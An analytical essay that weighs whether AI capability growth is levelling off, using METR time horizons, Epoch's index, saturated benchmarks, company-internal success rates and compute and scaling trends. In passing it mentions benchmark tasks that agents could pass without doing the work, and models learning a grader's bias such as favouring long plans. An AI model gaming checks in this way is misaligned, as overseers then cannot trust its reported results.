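| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
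| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | May 2026 | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

From GPT-4 to Mythos Preview, the horizon doubled about eight times in a little over three years. Random error can't explain this rise, since the top of GPT-4's interval is under 7 minutes and the bottom of Mythos Preview's is over 8 hours.

Neighbouring rows are harder to rank. The intervals for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 overlap for most of their length, so these figures alone don't prove that the later model was better. METR notes that comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than the intervals imply, because an unusually hard set of tasks lowers every model's result. Even so, a pause of a few months could easily be invisible on the chart.

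The doubling time depends on which years and which tasks METR includes.

| Period and tasks | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025, original tasks | About 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| Since 2019, revised tasks where available | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023, revised tasks | 131 days (interval 107 to 161) | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024, revised tasks | 89 days | 17-fold |
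| November 2026 update, with longer tasks | About 3.6 months | 10-fold |

The measurements show faster growth since 2023 than over the whole period, not a plateau. But part of the apparent speed comes from the choice of tasks. METR's January revision added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. These changes made the trend steeper and shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, even though both calculations used largely the same models.

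Kinniment and colleagues updated the series again on 20 November 2026, using longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, or roughly 40 hours. That is nearly three doublings from Claude Opus 4.5 in about a year. Task length continued to grow exponentially, doubling about every 3.6 months, although no model met METR's standard on tasks requiring judgment.

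A doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is longer than the 89 days METR calculated in January for the period since 2024, but the difference is too small to show that progress has slowed. METR's original tasks had given 109 days for the same period, so changing the tasks had already moved the figure by about as much.

The trend has also exceeded at least one informed forecast. In January 2026, Cotra's median prediction was a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of exceeding 40 hours. She had already allowed for some acceleration, since the long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours. By early March she considered her forecast much too conservative. A 40-hour working week is near the top of her range.

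### Errors that could hide or imitate a plateau

METR's figures for how long tasks take people are less reliable for longer tasks. METR had measured times from people for only 5 of the 31 tasks in the January collection that take at least eight hours, and it used estimates for the rest. This is partly because timing experts on long tasks is expensive. Having four experts attempt each of 30 forty-hour tasks would take 4,800 hours, more than two years of full-time work for one person.

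In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous writer ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's results, allowing for uncertainty in how long humans take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the time horizons were less certain. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised them by 28 to 47%.

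The doubling time is steadier because it depends only on ratios. If every human time is twice as long as it should be, horizons of 1, 2 and 4 hours are really 30 minutes, 1 hour and 2 hours, and they still double at each step.

An error that grows with task length would change the trend. Suppose a horizon appears to rise from 1 hour to 32 hours in 20 months. That is five doublings, or one every four months. If the one-hour figure is right but the 32-hour tasks actually take people 16 hours, there were only four doublings, and each took five months. The error could also go the other way. METR may have recruited more able people for the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they should and mean that horizons have grown faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not test this and asked METR for the data.

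Estimates of the 80% horizon vary more widely. In *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss (2026) argued that METR's figures were about ten times too high, because some tasks of a given length are much harder than others and pull down the average success rate. For what was probably Claude Opus 4.5, METR's figure was 42 minutes and Moss's was about 5. A statistician who works with METR agreed with the principle, but his model gave results about twice as high as METR's. He suspected that Moss had treated errors in the estimated human times as real differences in difficulty. Moss found that the dispute hardly affects the trend, since it changes when AI reaches a given horizon by about a year at most.

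Another possible distortion is the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are barely harder for AI. To check that their more flexible model wasn't merely fitting noise, they split the 79 families of related tasks into five groups and predicted the results for each group after fitting the model on the other four. Their model had better average scores than a version of METR's on all 12 measures of accuracy.

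The largest corrections are for older models, with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates fall outside METR's original intervals. For the strongest models, which matter most in a dispute about a current plateau, the two methods give almost the same results.

Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability without converting it to human time. When they rescaled these estimates to the units of METR's chart, the two series were nearly identical. So the steady rise isn't just a side effect of measuring in hours, at least up to May 2026, when their data end. They don't dispute the exponential trend.

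They do warn that the relationship could change for tasks longer than those METR had then. If each doubling of task length beyond 40 hours added three times as much difficulty for AI as before, an agent's horizon would double every 11 months instead of every 3.6, even if its ability kept improving at the same pace. The chart would show a marked slowdown caused entirely by the tasks. If difficulty instead barely rose with task length over some range, a small gain in ability would lengthen the horizon a lot, which could hide a real slowdown. Researchers can check for both by plotting difficulty against human time whenever METR adds longer tasks.

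### Combining many benchmarks into one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score for each model, without relying on how long tasks take people. A simple average wouldn't work because developers don't run every model on every benchmark, so a weak model tested only on easy questions could score higher than a strong model tested only on hard ones.

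The index solves this with item response theory, a statistical method that exam boards have used for decades to compare students who answered different questions. It assigns each model an ability score and each benchmark a difficulty score. In the simplest version, the logarithm of the odds that a model answers a question correctly equals the model's ability minus the benchmark's difficulty. The invented results below show how this puts four models on one scale.

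| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | Not taken | 0 |
| B | 88% | 12% | 2 |
| C | 98% | 50% | 4 |
| D | Not taken | 88% | 6 |

If the easy benchmark's difficulty is set at 0, Model A's score of 50% means its ability is also 0. Model B scores 88%, which corresponds to an ability of 2. Because B scores only 12% on the hard benchmark, that benchmark's difficulty must be 4, and the results for C confirm this. Model D scores 88% on the hard benchmark, so its ability is 2 points above that difficulty, at 6. D is therefore 6 points above A, even though they never took the same test.

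Real results aren't this consistent, so software finds the abilities and difficulties that fit them best overall. The method also accounts for how sharply each benchmark separates strong and weak models.

The example also shows how the index can keep rising after a benchmark saturates. From B to C, the score on the easy benchmark rises by only 10 points, and after that it can rise by at most 2 more. Ability still increases by 2 at every step, because scores on the hard benchmark now show the improvement. But if developers stopped creating harder benchmarks, the index would eventually fail to separate the best models too.

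Nguyen and Fithian note that combining so many benchmarks makes the scores harder to interpret than hours of human work. The zero point and unit size are arbitrary, so a score of 160 doesn't mean twice the ability of 80. The index is better at showing how models rank and whether the gains between them are growing or shrinking.

In 2026, the best scores were still rising. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports overall index scores of 162 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 166 for GPT-6 Astra. On versions of the index for individual fields, GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken the top two places, but in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that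 neither met Epoch's standard for an employee.

A straight line on an ability scale like this corresponds roughly to a steady doubling of METR's time horizon, because tasks get harder for AI by a similar amount with most doublings of the time they take humans. If the line becomes steeper, the time horizon is growing faster than exponentially. Epoch AI looked for such a change on several measures and found an acceleration on three, mostly in programming and mathematics. Anthropic's AECI benchmark scores have also risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), though METR is unsure of the cause.

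Epoch found no acceleration on another benchmark, WeirdML V2, where models work without external tools. Developers haven't focused on this kind of work in recent reinforcement learning, which may explain the difference. But Epoch had only about a year of results from before reasoning models appeared, so it could have missed a change. Scores on WeirdML V2 still rose steadily, so the result isn't evidence of a plateau. It is weak evidence that progress has accelerated only on the kinds of work developers train for.

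### Benchmarks that run out of questions

FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems, shows how quickly a benchmark can stop being useful. When its hardest section, Tier 4, appeared in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had solved, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch declared the tier saturated.

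Tier 4 scores can rise by only another 2.4 percentage points, so they will look almost flat from now on whether or not models keep improving. The benchmark was informative for little more than a year. Measuring whether AI is still getting better at mathematics now requires harder problems, such as ones that no mathematician has solved.

Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, which tests reasoning across many academic subjects, still have some room to rise. When Phan and colleagues (2025) introduced the test in *Humanity's Last Exam*, the best model scored 8%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2%. Fable could use tools, such as calculation software, so some of the gain may come from them.

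Even a perfect model might not earn all of the remaining 25.8 points, because some questions may be ambiguous or have wrong answers in the marking key. If 10% of the questions were faulty and models got no marks for them, scores would level off at 90%. Someone who didn't know about the faults might then conclude that the last tenth of the exam was beyond AI.

Rapid gains on a benchmark can also overstate general progress, because developers know which tests attract attention and can train models on similar problems. But such training wouldn't have raised scores from 5% to 97.6% if developers' methods had already reached their limit on expert-level questions. These results rule out a plateau on the tested kinds of problem during 2025 and 2026. They are much weaker evidence about work that doesn't resemble an exam.

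### Why a later plateau remains possible

The higher an S-curve's ceiling, the longer it looks like exponential growth. The table compares a quantity that doubles every period with an S-curve that has a ceiling of 1,000. Both start at 1, and the S-curve's value after *n* periods is 1,000 / (1 + 999 × 2^(−*n*)).

| Periods | Exponential | S-curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 |
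| 7 | 128 | 114 |
| 8 | 256 | 204 |
| 9 | 512 | 339 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 804 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 |

After five periods, the two curves differ by about 3%. After ten, they differ by a factor of two, and the S-curve is halfway to its ceiling. METR's error bars have historically been about a factor of two in each direction, so a single measurement might not distinguish the curves even then. A series of measurements would show the difference sooner, but not in the first few periods.

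METR has not fitted an S-curve to its own results, partly because it has seen no sign that the growth in time horizons is slowing, and partly because early estimates of the ceiling are unstable. The example above shows this instability. Suppose a researcher knows the starting value and the initial growth rate, and calculates the ceiling from the reading after five periods. A reading of 30 implies a ceiling of 465, 31 implies 961, 31.5 implies 1,953, and 32 implies no ceiling. An error of 5% in one measurement can therefore quadruple the estimated ceiling, and METR's errors are many times larger.

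In 2025, METR found that an exponential fitted the results from 2019 to March 2025 much better than linear or hyperbolic growth did. However, several other curves look almost the same as an exponential over that period.

Moss tested this by fitting four models of ability over time to the revised data, which included GPT-5.2. One was a straight line, which means exponential growth in the time horizon. Two could accelerate, and the last levelled off like an S-curve. All four fitted the existing results about equally well but gave very different forecasts for when AI will have an even chance of completing a task that takes a person a month.

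| How ability changes | Average forecast for a one-month horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | March 2028 to May 2029 |
| Quadratic, accelerating | November 2027 | March 2027 to October 2028 |
| Power law, also accelerating when fitted | January 2028 | May 2027 to January 2029 |
| Levelling off | Almost never | None |

The intervals cover only the uncertainty within each shape, not the larger uncertainty about which shape is right. Someone who considers levelling off as likely as the other shapes should allow a substantial chance that AI never reaches a one-month horizon on these tasks, even though the first interval is narrow. The data can't show how likely each shape is, so that has to be judged from other evidence, such as the supply of computing power and training data.

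Moss also tried a curve that becomes infinite at a particular date. The data barely changed his estimate of that date from the one implied by his starting assumptions. The measurements therefore don't confirm a runaway acceleration any more than they rule out a plateau.

Measurements can rule out low ceilings, such as the one implied by the S-curve that Ge and colleagues fitted, and will soon be able to test ceilings that are not much higher. Suppose the horizon is now one working week and would double every 3.6 months without a ceiling. With a ceiling of four weeks, after 11 months it would be only about three weeks instead of eight, and METR would probably notice. With a ceiling of 1,000 weeks, or about 20 years of human work, it would stay within 3% of the exponential for the next 18 months and take three years to fall to half of it.

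## Do gains on tests carry over to open-ended work?

A 40-hour time horizon does not necessarily mean that an agent could do a week's work in an office, because a program can check the result of nearly every task behind that figure. The newsletter Understanding AI points out that most AI benchmarks use tasks that are well-defined, self-contained and easy to verify. Much paid work does not fit that description. For example, a manager who decides which product to cancel has no automatic way to check whether the choice was right.

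### Why training favours checkable tasks

Reinforcement learning only works if some attempts at a problem succeed and the grader can tell which ones. If a model solves a problem once in ten tries, a batch of 16 attempts has an 81% chance of containing a success. If it solves the problem once in a thousand tries, the chance is 1.6%, so most batches contain no successful attempt to reinforce.

The grader's accuracy matters too. A program that runs tests on code is nearly always right. A judge who labels business plans good or bad might be right 60% of the time, and so label 60% of good plans and 40% of bad plans as good. That 20-point gap is a fifth of what a perfect judge would give, so training needs about 25 times as many attempts to learn the same thing. Extra attempts don't help if the judge's errors follow a pattern. If the judge favors long plans, for example, the model learns to write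 long plans.

Slow results cause a similar problem. Testing a piece of code may take a minute, while finding out whether a research direction was worth choosing may take two years, about a million times as long.

Developers can improve agents quickly where they can check the work quickly, cheaply and accurately. On other work, agents have to improve through broader pre-training, human ratings, or transfer, as when an agent that has learned to find mistakes in proofs also finds them in contracts. If transfer is weak and nobody finds better ways to grade this other work, AI could keep advancing in mathematics and programming but stall elsewhere.

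### METR's tests of judgement

The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues included tasks that require judgement and are relevant to automating AI research. In one of them, the test-design task, METR's staff scored the models' designs and found none useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article.

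But the same account quotes METR as saying that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. This assessment and the finding of no useful designs can both be accurate if a design can clear the bar without being good enough for METR to use.

A few verbal grades aren't enough to establish a growth rate, though. METR researcher Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

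There is more data on philosophical arguments. The nonprofit Redwood Research created LMCA, a dataset of over a thousand arguments in decision theory, philosophy and AI safety. Experts and a model each score the arguments, and researchers compare the scores. METR (2026) used it as one of five tests of Claude Opus 5.5 in September. Todd (2026) reports in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress* that models improved rapidly and steadily over three years, and calculates that they will match the experts in the first half of 2028 if the trend since 2023 continues. However, recognising a good argument is easier than inventing one, and a test that rewards agreement with experts can't show that a model has surpassed them.

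Agents' weaknesses are clearer when they have to run a whole project. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's tests. On a separate, more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. By September, METR (2026) considered Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 "on verifiable tasks", but that limited comparison does not show how much the model's judgement had improved.

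AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test closer to real science. The researchers asked the people who wrote two unpublished AI papers to write out the papers' main research questions. The researchers then gave the questions to leading agents, along with thousands of dollars' worth of model use and computing. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents could not have learned the answers in training. The researchers concluded that agents can't yet do this kind of research, though two papers are a small sample.

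Grading work only as right or wrong can also hide progress. In *three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, a researcher gave 12 models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, the task of reproducing a published AI safety experiment. In the experiment, two programs argue over which digit an image shows, revealing one pixel at a time, and a judge decides after seeing six. The researcher listed 14 requirements for a correct version and gave each model three attempts. The number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5, but almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed under right-or-wrong grading, which made the ability seem to appear all at once.

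The early attempts were so bad that a grader could hardly have told them apart, so in 2023 the task would have looked unsuitable for reinforcement learning. Once models could produce partial solutions, the same 14 requirements worked well as a marking scheme. Some of today's "uncheckable" tasks may become trainable in the same way. That is less likely for tasks where experts can't agree on the requirements or where, unlike in this experiment, there is no known correct answer.

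### What AI companies see in their own work

AI companies can also observe agents doing work their staff need done. OpenAI published *Research acceleration* (2026) in two parts, in September and November. The table shows the November estimates of how often agents completed researchers' tasks without human help, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

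| Estimated time for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates at least doubled in seven months, but agents still failed at most of these tasks or needed help with them. Success rates also varied widely by type of work. EconoTimes reports 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. Code can be tested, so difficulty in checking the work doesn't fully explain the low figure. A task may also be hard because the new code has to fit into a large existing system, or because it requires knowledge that nobody has written down.

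For the September figures, OpenAI had an AI agent judge whether each task had succeeded, and left out those it couldn't judge. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. If the same was true in October and the two reports count tasks the same way, agents succeeded on more than 70% of these tasks when people could step in, twice their rate alone.

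OpenAI announced in the same report that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. High-level planning still made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote.

Researchers evidently find the agents useful despite the failures. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at OpenAI's customer prices, and one in ten was using more than $7,000. By November, some were using up to $23,000 a day, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). An agent that fails half the time can still save work if failures are quick to spot and several agents can run at once.

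Google published comparable data in the model card, or technical summary, for Gemini 4 Argon. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

### Are the benchmark horizons thirty times too long?

Naam gets his ratios of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google by converting a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index into the 80% time horizon that METR would be expected to find, then dividing this by the horizon inside the company that made the model. For *AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 scenario in which AI rapidly becomes superintelligent, the ratios are 111 and 114.

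He also calculates that the best model available on 1 September should have had a horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The ratios of 33 and 41 therefore correspond to a benchmark horizon of between 6 and 7 hours.

That seems about right for METR's chart. METR's 80% horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 was roughly an eighth of its 50% horizon. At the same proportion, the 40-hour horizons of late 2026 would correspond to 80% horizons of 5 hours, so the 26.7-hour figure would be several times too high. That figure also compares the best model from any company with the models that OpenAI's and Google's staff were using, so the ratios of 33 and 41 are fairer.

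Even these ratios compare different things. METR times contractors who are new to the task, whereas an estimate of "human time" inside OpenAI may be based on someone who already knows the code. If a newcomer takes three times as long as an insider, that alone makes the benchmark horizon three times as long.

METR also dropped or changed faulty tasks in its January revision, mostly because the descriptions were confusing, the scoring contained errors, or agents could pass without doing the work. Nobody screens a researcher's everyday requests this way, so they may be ambiguous or require access that the agent doesn't have.

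A few impossible tasks greatly shorten an 80% horizon. The agent from the earlier example has a 50% horizon of 32 minutes and an 80% horizon of about six and a half minutes. If 15% of tasks of every length become impossible, its 50% horizon falls to 21 minutes, but its 80% horizon falls to 1.3 minutes, because it must now complete 94% of the remaining tasks. Together with a threefold difference in human times, this would explain a factor of 15, which is nearly half of Naam's factor of 33, or well over half on a logarithmic scale. The 15% and the threefold difference are both invented, but neither is extreme.

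The standard of success differs too. OpenAI's figures include only tasks completed without intervention, so they may leave out tasks that the agent would have completed on its own if a researcher hadn't stepped in to save time.

Other differences inflate the internal figures. Researchers choose which tasks to delegate, and presumably keep many that they expect agents to fail. Leaving out uncertain outcomes could also raise the success rate, since an agent's failures may be harder to recognise than its successes.

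The choice of tasks can also distort measured growth. METR acknowledges that, like most benchmark developers, it mainly creates tasks that models can't yet do but might manage in one or two years. Progress on such tasks will tend to look faster than progress on work in general. Inside a company, success rates rise more slowly than agents' ability, because staff give agents harder jobs as the agents improve.

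Naam argues that the gap between benchmark and internal horizons is widening. The percentages in the table above allow a rough check. Fitting METR's curve through the two groups of tasks, and treating them as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours (the geometric middle of each range), gives these horizons for OpenAI's internal work:

| Chance of success | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
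| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6-fold |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, a horizon would grow almost fourfold in the same seven months, so Naam is right that internal horizons are growing more slowly. But the difference is much smaller at a 50% success rate, where the internal horizon doubles about every five months. The 80% figures are less certain because they come from extending the curve to tasks far shorter than any in the two groups, though the October figure is close to Naam's 12 minutes.

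The gap in level is also smaller at 50%, where a 40-hour benchmark horizon is about 18 times the internal figure of 2 hours 13 minutes. Agents at OpenAI are rapidly getting better at long tasks, but they still fail too many short ones for anyone to rely on them without checking. These failures seriously limit automation, but they don't look like a sign that ability has stopped improving.

### Paid work and finished products

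*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on freelance projects that clients had paid for, in fields such as architecture and video animation. The score is how often human judges considered an agent's result at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

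This is some of the strongest evidence that AI is improving at tasks a program can't grade, such as making an animation that would satisfy a client. The gain is also too large to be explained by luck on a few projects. But a freelance project starts with a written brief and ends with a file that someone can inspect. The client has already decided what is worth making, which may be the harder part. Even Fable 5.2 fell short of the professional on nearly three in five projects.

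On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's fee and a model's success rate. METR's note on the limits of time horizons doesn't explain why. Higher-paid jobs don't seem to be just longer versions of lower-paid ones.

Gains in coding activity also carry over only partly to finished software. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

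Bottlenecks could explain this. Suppose writing code makes up 36% of the work behind a release, and the rest is deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and dealing with users. If AI makes the coding 2.8 times as fast and changes nothing else, releases rise by 30%. Even if coding took no time, releases would rise by only 56%. For a larger increase, AI would have to speed up the other 64% of the work.

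Alternatively, some of the extra code may have little value, or may go into improving existing products instead of releasing new ones. Whichever explanation is right, the rise in activity overstates the rise in useful output. The study measured what people did with AI tools, so it doesn't show how well an agent could handle the whole job.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who worked together at Princeton University, have built a general argument on gaps like these. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed society profoundly but over decades. They argue that better methods have to be turned into useful products, which people and organisations then have to adopt, and that each step takes time. They don't think AI is trivial or that its methods have stopped improving.

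Narayanan and Kapoor expect the large gains from AI to be delayed, as they were with electric motors, especially where mistakes are dangerous and regulators demand evidence of safety. Factories gained little at first from replacing steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came decades later, after owners had redesigned buildings and working methods around electricity. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that benchmarks measure the parts of a job that are easiest to measure. Passing a bar exam does not show that a model can do a lawyer's work. They expect that people will increasingly specify and supervise what AI does, and will remain in control of it.

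According to Newsroom America, Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised that the models did poorly on METR's open-ended tasks, and he welcomed the move towards more creative tests. OpenAI's internal figures and the study of software releases also fit the position well.

Todd makes the best reply, which is that AI can be worse at something without improving slowly at it. On Harvey LAB, a benchmark of realistic legal work, GPT-5.4 completed none of the tasks in March 2026, and GPT-6.2 completed about 16% by November. Another benchmark measures research taste by having models design experiments that achieve the most with the least computing, and progress on it sped up around the start of 2026. Todd thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to check, and that the usual training methods also work on them, but more slowly. He concedes that AI may be improving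 more slowly than average at research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing.

On this view, Naam's ratios are less discouraging than they look. At one doubling every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap is a delay of about 18 months. If real work followed the same path as the benchmarks 18 months later, the gap would stay at 33-fold and neither would plateau. OpenAI's figures suggest that the delay is growing, since its internal horizons double more slowly, but performance on real work could still improve rapidly.

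Todd's evidence is biased because the benchmarks he cites need a way to score the work, which leaves out the tasks that are hardest to judge. His evidence is stronger on AI's abilities than on its adoption. He says spending on AI for law roughly tripled in 2026, but spending doesn't show how much legal work has changed. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept all his benchmark results and still expect courts and law firms to take decades to reorganise.

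AI companies are the most likely exception to slow adoption. They can use a new agent on the day they finish it, they already have the computing power, and their researchers are used to working around agents' mistakes. If agents transform any work quickly, it will probably be AI research, well before most of the economy.

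## What could make progress level off?

AI has improved mainly because effective compute has grown, so a plateau could begin if growth slows in any of its three sources: hardware, spending and algorithms. Genewein and colleagues estimate that these multiply effective compute by 1.5, 2.5 and 3 a year, respectively, or by about 11 together. The hardware trend has lasted six decades, and the other two about one decade.

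If companies held spending at today's level, effective compute would still grow 1.5 × 3 = 4.5-fold a year. Genewein and colleagues also cite a higher estimate for algorithmic progress, about sixfold a year, which would raise the total to ninefold. Actual growth might be slower than either figure, because researchers need computing power to find better algorithms. An idea that works in a small model can fail in a large one, so experiments have to grow along with the models. Good ideas may also become harder to find.

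### From computing power to ability

Scaling laws describe how a model's prediction error falls as its developers use more computing to train it. The simplest version is a power law:

L = a × C^(−α)

Here C is the amount of computation used in training, and a and α are constants that researchers estimate from smaller models. L is the "loss", which is high when the model gives a low probability to the word that actually comes next. If the model typically gives that word a probability of 1/8, the loss is ln 8, or about 2.08. Researchers often convert this to "perplexity", the number of equally likely words that would give the same uncertainty, which is 8 in this example.

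Researchers found in 2020 that the exponent for language models was roughly 0.05. With that exponent, ten times the computing multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05) = 0.89, a cut of about 11%. The next tenfold increase cuts 11% of what is left, so halving the loss takes about a million times the computing. Fuller versions of the law add a constant for the loss from text that nobody could predict, such as a stranger's phone number.

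The table applies this exponent to different kinds of slowdown.

| What keeps growing | Growth in effective compute per year | Time to grow a thousandfold | Cut in loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware, spending and algorithms | 11.25-fold | 2.9 years | 11% |
| Hardware and algorithms | 4.5-fold | 4.6 years | 7% |
| Hardware and spending | 3.75-fold | 5.2 years | 6% |
| Hardware only | 1.5-fold | 17 years | 2% |

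A cut of a few per cent in the loss can reflect a large improvement, because most of the loss comes from words that don't matter much, such as a choice between "big" and "large". Suppose a passage of 1,000 words has a total loss of 2,000, and only ten of the words depend on working out a calculation. If a better model raises the probability of each of those ten from 5% to 95%, it now almost always gets the calculation right, but the total loss falls by only about 29, or 1.5%.

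Small improvements also compound over long tasks. An agent that makes a fatal mistake on 1% of its steps completes a 100-step task 37% of the time. If that rate falls to 0.5%, it succeeds 61% of the time. Scaling laws don't predict these error rates, though. Genewein and colleagues also note that simple scaling laws have failed in some settings after predicting well in others.

Recent figures count against the idea that pre-training has already reached its limit. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed data that OpenAI had published on 13 models, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's code, which it had kept out of training. The models' loss on this code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, seven times as fast. Loss has also fallen over time for Anthropic's models, according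 to a chart that the company's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

The faster rate may not last. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer gw (2026) thinks OpenAI failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then caught up by using the accumulated research and computing power all at once. If so, the loss should soon fall more slowly again. Less than a year of data at the faster rate is too little to show whether this explanation is right.

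### Shortage of human-written text

Developers need more text to train larger models, and people don't write it fast enough. A common rule of thumb is that training data should grow with the square root of the computing used. Computing for the largest training runs has grown about fourfold each year, so the text needed would double each year. If a developer now used an eighth of all suitable text, for example, it would need all of it in three years. Genewein and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the supply could run out within this decade. Video and other media would extend the supply, but people can't produce those fast enough either.

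Models can write text in any quantity, but training a model repeatedly on its own unfiltered output can stop its progress or make it worse. For the model to improve, the output it trains on has to be better than what it usually produces. This is possible in mathematics, because a model that usually fails at a problem may still solve it in a few of many attempts. A checking program can pick out the correct solutions, and the developer can train the next model on those alone. AlphaZero learned board games similarly. It used search to find better moves than its network would have chosen, then trained the network on them.

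Agents can also gather data by acting in simulations, where more computing power produces more experience. Genewein and colleagues therefore expect a shortage of text to slow progress at most, provided these methods can scale. That seems right for mathematics, programming and games, but less convincing for subjects where new information must come from outside the computer, such as the side effects of a drug or the reasons a company's customers are leaving.

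### Money, chips and energy

Spending can't go on growing 2.5-fold a year for long. At that rate, a company that spent $10 billion on computing this year would be spending almost $1 trillion a year in five years and $95 trillion a year in ten, close to the world's current annual output. But the forecasts in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggest that limits on energy and chips need not slow this growth before 2030.

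Progress might level off sooner if investors stop expecting AI to earn enough to justify paying for larger data centres. Genewein and colleagues consider the returns hard to estimate. Engineering problems could also reduce how much computation the money buys. Thousands of chips have to exchange data during training, and as models grow, the chips can spend more of their time waiting for data.

Falling costs make a plateau less likely. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen 5- to 10-fold a year since 2023, or 13-fold by another calculation. Some of that drop comes from price competition, which can't continue indefinitely. Cheaper AI also helps customers satisfied with today's abilities more than developers trying to surpass them, since a more capable model may need much more computing power than the last. A funding shortage would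 therefore probably slow improvement in the best models while existing abilities kept spreading.

### Costlier training and longer computation

Reinforcement learning gives a model much less information per unit of computing than pre-training does. In pre-training, the model gets feedback on every word it predicts. In reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail mark, it gets at most one bit for a whole attempt, which may be 10,000 words long. The problem gets worse as agents take on longer tasks, because an attempt that runs to 10 million words may still end in a single pass or fail.

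Developers could ignore this cost at first. When reinforcement learning takes up 1% of a training budget, a company can spend ten times as much on it and raise the total by only 9%. Once it takes up half the budget, the same tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. According to Genewein and colleagues, the later stages of training have begun to use as much computing as pre-training or more, so the cheap increases are largely over.

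Having a model compute for longer on each task has a similar drawback, and the customer pays for the extra computing every time. If each extra ten points on a test takes ten times as much computing, an answer that cost $1 will cost $1,000 after a 30-point gain. Genewein and colleagues also say that today's models have fairly limited room to improve this way before their performance levels off.

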